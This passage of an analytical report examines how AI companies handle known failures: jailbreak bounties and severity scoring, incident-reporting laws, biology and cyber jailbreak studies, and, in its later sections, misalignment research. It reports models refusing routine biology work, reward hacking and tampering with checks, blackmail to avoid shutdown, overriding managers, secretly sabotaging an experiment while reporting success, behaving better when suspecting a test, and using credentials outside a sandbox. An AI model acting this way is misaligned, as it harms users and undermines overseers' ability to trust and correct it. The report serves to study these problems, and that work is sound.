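| OpenAI, biology (April to June 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for five set questions | Other subjects and models |
| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, alignment issues |
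| Anthropic, by invitation | Flaws in Claude's safety classifiers, especially universal jailbreaks | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Potential jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks, submitted for review | Jailbreaks that only reveal the model's standing instructions |

The companies have a reasonable argument for these limits. A bounty works best when each payment removes one flaw. FAR.AI's tests suggest that millions of combinations of known techniques could work on Grok 4.5, and a company that paid for each one would spend a lot without making the model much safer.

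But bounties also give people little reason to retest old flaws. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues that Google already knows about. This stops people from claiming money for someone else's discovery, but a researcher who shows that a two-year-old fault still exists may also earn nothing, even though such retests are needed to document how long faults persist.

Legal protection for testers is also uneven. In May 2026 Anthropic moved its disclosure programme into its bug bounty on HackerOne, a site that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The old programme's listing indicated legal protection for ordinary security research, but its separate entry for AI research was blank. That may mean only that nobody had filled it in.

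### Grading a jailbreak

Companies and governments also lack a shared way to decide which reports are urgent. In June 2026 a disagreement over one jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a consistent way to assess and fix such flaws. In July it published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has four criteria:

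- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

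The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0. Assessors can raise the final level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

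This is a sensible way to set priorities, but a jailbreak can drop to level 0 while the model behaves as before. Some old failures could therefore disappear from a company's list of urgent problems without anyone repairing them. Making a jailbreak public raises its score by adding points for discoverability. The scale covers only cyberattacks, and it doesn't set deadlines or define when a jailbreak counts as fixed.

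*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving part of this work to two US government agencies. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge how severe it is and decide what to publish. Testing variants would show whether a company had blocked more than the exact wording reported, and testing other models would find shared flaws. This is close to the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues want, but security agencies would run it, and the public might learn less from it.

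### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the authorities.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Developers must report possible corrective measures, and the European Commission can order them to reduce serious risks |
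| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving injury, death or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None for the reported fault |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 72 hours | None for the reported fault |

These duties are designed for disasters. The "gorilla" label, the invented citations and the Inception jailbreak wouldn't trigger the California duty unless they contributed to something far worse. The EU duty could cover some cases of bias, because a model that leads an employer to break discrimination law may have caused a serious incident. The EU has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which require a provider to correct, withdraw or disable a system that doesn't comply. But the EU moved to postpone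 these rules before they took effect.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. These near misses can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. SB 53 covers only one narrow kind. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

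Misalignment that harms nobody mostly falls outside these laws. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had caused a flood of activity on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident didn't clearly fit either category. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws wouldn't cover such events.

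OpenAI has since filled part of this gap voluntarily. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what kinds of misalignment the company will disclose, how it will decide and what each report will contain. The same day, it released six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

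The framework gives outsiders dated descriptions of faults they could hardly have found themselves, and the dates let them measure how long those faults persist. But OpenAI decides what to report and can change the rules at any time. Before the framework came out, Johnston had warned that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for broader laws. The framework would also do little for an outsider whose report of a jailbreak has gone unanswered, because it covers misalignment at OpenAI.

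### Publishing a flaw that has no fix

When a company doesn't respond, the finder can still go public. This can work, as the BBC's questions to OpenAI did to some extent. Sridharkumar and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 flaws in Python packages that found developers repaired about 41% only after the flaws became public. Developers would have made some of those repairs anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of publicity. Publication also warns customers, who can turn off a feature or check its output more carefully while they wait for a repair.

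The main objection is that attackers read the same reports. Przymus and colleagues cite an analysis of 14,000 software flaws published between 1996 and 2006. It found that 95% of the exploits (programs or methods that use a flaw) were available within a month of publication. Patches were available in that time for only 55% to 85% of the flaws. A jailbreak can spread even faster because the published prompt is the attack and needs no programming. The BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt.

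Anthropic argues that publishing software flaws responsibly does more good than harm, because a report helps defenders fix a flaw more than it helps attackers exploit it. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because only the company that runs a chatbot can change its safeguards, whereas thousands of organisations can protect themselves by installing a software patch. Publishing a working jailbreak prompt helps attackers directly, but it helps defenders mainly by putting pressure on the company.

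Publicity can put most of the same pressure on a company without revealing the prompt that triggers the failure. Someone who finds a failure could publish the date of the report, the company's answer, the kind of harm and the latest retest result, and give the prompt only to the company and a trusted body that could check the claim. There is even less reason for secrecy about biased answers and invented facts, since an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot makes up court cases.

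The hardest question is how long to wait before publishing. In software, someone who finds a flaw usually agrees to stay silent until the patch is ready. If nobody knows how to remove a whole family of jailbreaks, waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing. A fixed deadline avoids this, but it can pass while the jailbreak still works, and then the finder has to decide how much detail is safe to release.

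## Do failures disappear when a company has strong reason to fix them?

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a company, but pressure helps only if the company knows how to fix it. Cases in which a company had a great deal to lose can therefore help show whether failures persist mainly because incentives are weak or because nobody knows how to fix them. If incentives are the main cause, a failure should disappear once leaving it alone does the company enough harm, but if nobody knows how to fix it, it should persist however much the company wants it gone.

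A fair test has to measure a company's motive to fix a failure by what the company stood to lose, not by how hard it worked on the fix. Otherwise the test would be circular, because we would be inferring the motive from whether the failure was fixed.

### Biological weapons

Few failures worry AI companies more than a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Such a disaster would probably also bring lawsuits and strict regulation.

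The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier model, they needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The later model took about 40 times as long, more than seven hours, and required a new, complex attack that succeeded 89% of the time. The Institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

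The 40-fold figure compares only two models, which the Institute doesn't name, so it isn't a rate of progress for the whole industry. On a single model, the Institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.

This is better evidence for the incentive argument, because the company and the available techniques were the same in both cases. But the two subjects may not be equally hard to protect. The Institute notes that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect, since blocking it inconveniences fewer customers.

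Models don't seem to become much more secure just by becoming more capable. Using attacks from a public contest, the Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

### What the effort bought

Some of that effort went into better safety classifiers. Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to write example requests and answers, including imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. The classifier that checks answers can stop an answer before it is complete.

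In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a strict prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The team then trained a more lenient version of the classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is small enough to be due to chance.

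In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. It held for five days, but over the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the contest, though in a commercial product it could have done so as soon as it noticed an attack.

The next version needed much less computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screened every conversation with a quick check of the model's internal activity and sent only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing.

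It is less clear that the new version is harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older version. If the new version were no better than the old one, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in that many attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

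In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. After a year of work, companies with strong reason to prevent such attacks had made them much harder but hadn't eliminated them.

### Biology tests from 2026

Simpler methods also still work to some extent. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. This is a less demanding test than finding a universal jailbreak.

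The 88% success rate in the article's headline is probably not a rate for biology. It matches a result from Cisco's earlier test of general harms, published in May as *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in that test rose from 34.2% with a single message to 88.3% when the attacker could continue the conversation. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 2.7% to 24.7%.

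Biologists have found similar gaps. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (Dance) describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Esvelt considered some of the answers too dangerous to share.

The security company Gray Swan has tested newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. However, one success might yield only part of what the attacker needs.

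This protection has also led AI systems to refuse legitimate work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so they were not good at telling the two apart.

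Anthropic accepted a particularly large loss of usefulness when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, diverting almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the model's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut diverted requests by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 still doesn't handle requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remains of little use to professional biologists.

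### The same attacks on four companies' models

In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, companies' models differed widely in how well they resisted the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools could spend $24 to find a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks. The tests found no universal jailbreak in any subject for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost of finding one is more than $14,000, if one exists. FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology" because companies have publicly described the defences that would close the gap, and some already use them.

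That explains the gap between companies well. Grok's developer, xAI, could have copied methods that its competitors already used, so a lack of techniques can't be why its model was so much weaker. xAI may have started to catch up since. Its *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published about a month after FAR.AI's results, reports that Grok 4.6 did best in LatchBio's test at refusing hazardous tasks while completing routine ones. That test used disguised requests rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether Grok 4.6 would resist FAR.AI's attacks.

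FAR.AI's claim is less convincing for the best-defended models, which Timm and colleagues tested only with fixed attacks. The trade news site Forkast reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI found none. Although a company can choose to match its best competitor's security, none has yet shown that it can stop every expert attacker.

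### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The strongest pressure on an AI company over a single jailbreak came from the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

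On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the government's letter gave no details. The company also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually.

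The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

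Anthropic therefore blocked this instance within 18 days, while the Inception jailbreak apparently still worked on its chatbot 19 months after publication. Anthropic had a reported method to block in both cases, but only the first had taken its newest product off the market. This contrast strongly supports the incentive argument for single instances, although the evidence for both outcomes comes only from statements by interested parties.

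### Whether there was anything to fix

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, argued that Anthropic shouldn't have had to block these requests. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused the researchers' request to review code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several manual steps.

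Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, since a programmer repairing a flaw needs a model that can find it, correct it and check the correction. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Fortune (2026) relayed her account but noted that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to repair them. The same ability could help an attacker.

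Amazon's concern seems to have been narrower. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with the concern, who said it centred on Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw. Security teams often use such code too. Alex Stamos, a security researcher who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

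Anthropic's later tests support that point. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but right that blocking it would hurt defenders. The fix may also have reduced the risk very little. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model that could also find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may get much the same help. Like Google when it blocked the word "gorilla", Anthropic ended a visible problem for itself by giving up a useful function.

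Pressure to fix one jailbreak also did not eliminate other jailbreaks for cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government restricted access to GPT-5.6 too, the model in which the UK's Institute found universal jailbreaks.

### Invented facts

Hallucination persists even though companies have strong reason to fix it. Customers can see invented facts and suffer from them, and a company whose chatbot never made anything up would have a large advantage in law, medicine and finance. Even with web search, OpenAI's better models still make false claims about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than GPT-4o did.

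However, the company's motive is mixed, because customers want a chatbot to answer their questions as well as to be correct. A company can block nearly every question about dangerous pathogens and lose few customers. It can't prevent factual errors this way, because any subject may include something the model doesn't know. Most customers would find it tiresome if a chatbot avoided errors by declining half of their questions, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on one hard test.

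Defenders of the incentive argument can therefore say that companies have never wanted accuracy regardless of the tradeoffs. That is true, but it also partly supports the technical argument. Customers would like a model that is always right and answers as many questions as before, and any company would gain by selling one. No company does, which suggests that nobody knows how to build one.

When a technique does exist, as with web search, companies build it into their products. The increase in invented legal citations is harder to explain by motive. OpenAI had nothing to gain from it, so the company either didn't notice the change or couldn't prevent it without giving up something else.

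### Motive and improvement compared

The table lists these cases and some earlier ones, roughly from the strongest motive to the weakest. The order is a judgement based on what each company could lose.

| Failure | What the company stood to lose | Improvement | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reported method on Claude Fable 5 | Its newest product, already withdrawn for all users | Over 99% of attempts blocked within 18 days, by Anthropic's account | Other jailbreaks; more harmless coding requests flagged |
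| Jailbreaks for biological weapons, best-defended models | Responsibility for a catastrophe; regulation | Expert time up from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models | Universal jailbreaks that take more effort to find |
| Invented facts | Customers, though refusing to answer also loses them | Large for long answers with search; uneven for citations | False claims and invented citations |
| Face analysis errors at the companies named in the first audit | Reputation | Large at two companies, partial at IBM | Higher error rates for darker-skinned women |
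| Other harmful requests to a model well defended on biology | Usually less than for biological weapons | Unknown; a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes | Easily found jailbreaks |
| Inception on Claude | Little, before the stock market listing | None that lasted | Same wording apparently still works |

A company's motive to fix a failure predicts fairly well whether the failure will become rarer or harder to trigger. It also explains why one company can protect some subjects much better than others, and why competitors with similar methods available get such different results. But pressure has ended, or nearly ended, only single instances. None of the families of failures in the table has disappeared, although the incentive argument implies that enough pressure should end a failure.

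Technical difficulty explains the failures that remain after companies have spent a great deal on protection, since experts still broke the best-defended systems. It is a weaker explanation for the large differences between companies and subjects, and for old failures that remain unfixed, because a company that can block one reported method in 18 days doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to block another.

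The side effects of fixes help explain why companies make more progress on some failures than on others, even when their motives are equally strong. They have made the most progress where they can refuse broadly without annoying many customers, as with biological weapons. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders make similar requests, and preventing errors about ordinary facts is harder still. But side effects can be reduced. Anthropic's second classifier system flagged far fewer ordinary requests than the first, with no sign that it was easier to break.

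Poor reporting explains little here, because the companies knew about all three failures. But the Fable 5 dispute showed how much trouble a report can cause when a company and a government disagree about its severity. Anthropic's draft scale is meant to address such disagreements.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

These comparisons aren't controlled. Companies choose which failures to work on, and they may choose the ones they expect to fix. With biological weapons, companies have a strong motive to act and the subject is relatively easy to block, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Grok 4.5 improved only on biology, which looks like a targeted effort, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing what the company changed.

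A company could run a randomized experiment on failures of moderate severity. It should exclude failures involving weapons, because withholding a fix for those would be wrong. It could sort 40 known failures into 20 pairs, so that the two in each pair are about equally hard to trigger and filters for them would block about the same number of harmless requests. A coin toss would decide which failure in each pair gets a fixed budget of staff and computing for six months, while the other gets only routine maintenance.

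Outside testers who didn't know which failures had received the money would then retest all 40, using the original prompts, new variants and harmless requests that resemble them. They would also need a common measure of success, which is still missing even for biological misuse, the most closely studied subject. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

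If the money made no difference, the funded failure would improve more in about half of the 20 pairs, and the chance of that happening in 15 or more pairs would be only about 2%. A result that lopsided would show that many of the unfunded failures had persisted because the company neglected them. If the rates of the funded failures leveled off well above zero, even after the company doubled the budget, the obstacle would probably be technical. If the rates fell only when the model also refused more harmless requests, the obstacle would be the side effects of the fixes.

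## How well companies have corrected misaligned behaviour already found

Most of the failures so far are errors, or come from people misusing a model. In cases of misalignment, the model itself pursues aims or uses means that its developer didn't intend. For example, it may cheat on a task or enter computer systems without permission. Companies have a strong commercial reason to correct this, because customers can't leave an agent to work alone if it may break the rules. They have reported some very large improvements, though mostly in their own tests.

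### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the score was meant to measure. Developers often train a model on programming problems by rewarding it when its code passes automatic checks. A model that tampers with the checks gets the same reward as one that writes good code, so training can reinforce cheating.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described increasingly clear cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of its tasks. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would object, so they had not misunderstood what users wanted.

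*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small comparison of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Among Anthropic's models, cheating increased from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, then fell with the later Opus 4. Small changes to the set-up altered the results, so the ranking is rough.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats but left it misaligned when it acted as an agent. Anthropic got better results by telling the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other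 behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Section 4a*, has the clearest figures from 2026. They show how often each model cheated on tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface when its instructions discouraged cheating.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.8% |

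Mythos Preview's rate is about an eighth of Opus 4.6's. But the figure depends on the added instructions, and customers who don't forbid cheating may see more of it. METR's 2025 tasks were also different, so the two sets of results can't form a single trend.

Failures of this kind have continued despite these improvements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a later study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that an Anthropic agent cheated on one of METR's tests even though its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds.

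Reward hacking may be especially hard to remove because it comes from flaws in how training tasks are scored. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating. The developer has to find and repair the faulty tasks, and it keeps adding new tasks, which may also be faulty.

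### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model worked as an agent at a fictional company. In the best-known test, the model learned from company email that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs of one version of this test, and models from other companies did much the same.

Anthropic has corrected blackmail more thoroughly than any other misaligned behaviour in the public record. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to the company, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on tests for it. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence of a general correction because, as Kutasov and colleagues explain, Anthropic trained both on situations that closely resembled the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards,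 but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic relied on broader training, including the conversations about ethical dilemmas described earlier. In one experiment, training on stories in which AI behaves well and documents about the company's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Such gains lasted through later rounds of training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests without having trained on near-copies of them, which is much better evidence of a real change than Haiku 4.5's perfect score.

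The result is less certain because it depends on how carefully the company prepares the training material. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a single step, in which Claude rewrote the example answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Another company that copied the general idea might reduce misbehaviour much less.

The second is that the tests are now famous. The experiments used models whose main training took place before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training couldn't have included them. The training data for newer models probably does, and a model that recognises the scenario about the engineer and his affair may also recognise which answer Anthropic wants.

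New scenarios avoid that problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory where managers had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. They ran the scenario 20 times per model and counted how often the agent interfered with the experiment anyway.

| Model | Interfered and told the team | Interfered secretly |
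|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled the part of the experiment it objected to and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when a manager asked detailed questions.

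Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail tests but overrode its managers in 8 of 20 runs of this scenario. It always told them, which is far less dangerous than sabotage because they could reverse the change. Still, the correction had evidently not taught the model to leave a final decision to the people in charge. These results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different scenario might have led the other models to misbehave.

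Lynch and colleagues also show why a simple rule wouldn't fix the problem. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. In a different run, it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Training a model to obey more would make it more likely to help with this kind of concealment, while training it to intervene more would make it more likely to act after being told to stop.

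### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported the largest proportional improvement. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., September 2025) examines covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained a version of o3 to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. In tests that differed from the training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

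That is a thirtyfold reduction, and using different tests avoids the weakness of Anthropic's near-copies. But the team also found that o3 took fewer covert actions when it identified a situation as a test, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

There is little evidence on whether the correction reached later products. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never interfered secretly in the laboratory scenario, but 40 runs without such interference rule out only rates above about 7%. One case in a METR study, published months after the training experiment, counts against a lasting correction. According to Futurism, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence, which is a covert action by almost any definition.

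### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens nearly all of these results. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

In Anthropic's original blackmail study, researchers added an instruction for Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the engineer in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

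If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

*a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

With Opus 4's two rates, a model that never recognised a test would blackmail someone in 55% of tests, and a model that recognised 90% of tests would do so in about 11%. The measured rate would fall by four-fifths even though the model would be just as likely to blackmail someone when it believed the situation was real.

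Newer models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and another model scores the findings. A high score means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

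The Institute's figure is much higher partly because considering a possibility is a weaker condition than acting on it. Neither figure measures whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does acknowledge, among its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

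Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

Tests become harder to disguise as models improve, so the better goal is a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. To measure this, a company has to change how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping everything else the same, then publish the rate of misaligned behaviour in both conditions.

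### Leaving the sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps an agent away from systems outside its task. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with results from a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers these results, which show in how many scenarios a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

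| Model | Scenarios with outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a twelvefold reduction between Mythos 5, released in June, and Mythos 5.2, released five months later. The gap between the two newer models is too small to be meaningful. It isn't clear which change produced the improvement. Anthropic promised more training in July, after Mythos 5 went to excessive lengths in a security test, and that training may have contributed.

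Evaluation awareness makes the size of the improvement uncertain. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never used outside files when it recognised a test. If it recognised 43% of the scenarios, its overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of about 5.4% in the rest, still far below 39%. If it recognised 96%, the rate in the rest would be about 78%. Both recognition rates come from other tests, and the second case is unlikely because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still misbehave. But the 3.1% can't be interpreted without knowing how the model behaved when it didn't suspect a test.

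Even if the 3.1% rate is accurate, there is about a 50% chance of at least one breach in 22 such scenarios, assuming they are independent. Ordinary work should offer fewer opportunities for a breach than a sandbox with deliberate holes, but customers give agents many more than 22 tasks.

Progress between the two Mythos versions was also uneven. In September Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which the company rated as low severity. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to lie.

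### What happened on real systems

Incidents on real systems avoid some of the problems of artificial tests, but they seldom show how often misbehaviour occurs. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. These cases show that misbehaviour wasn't confined to tests set in fictional companies, but, like the tally of court cases with invented citations, the count can't show whether the behaviour is becoming more common.

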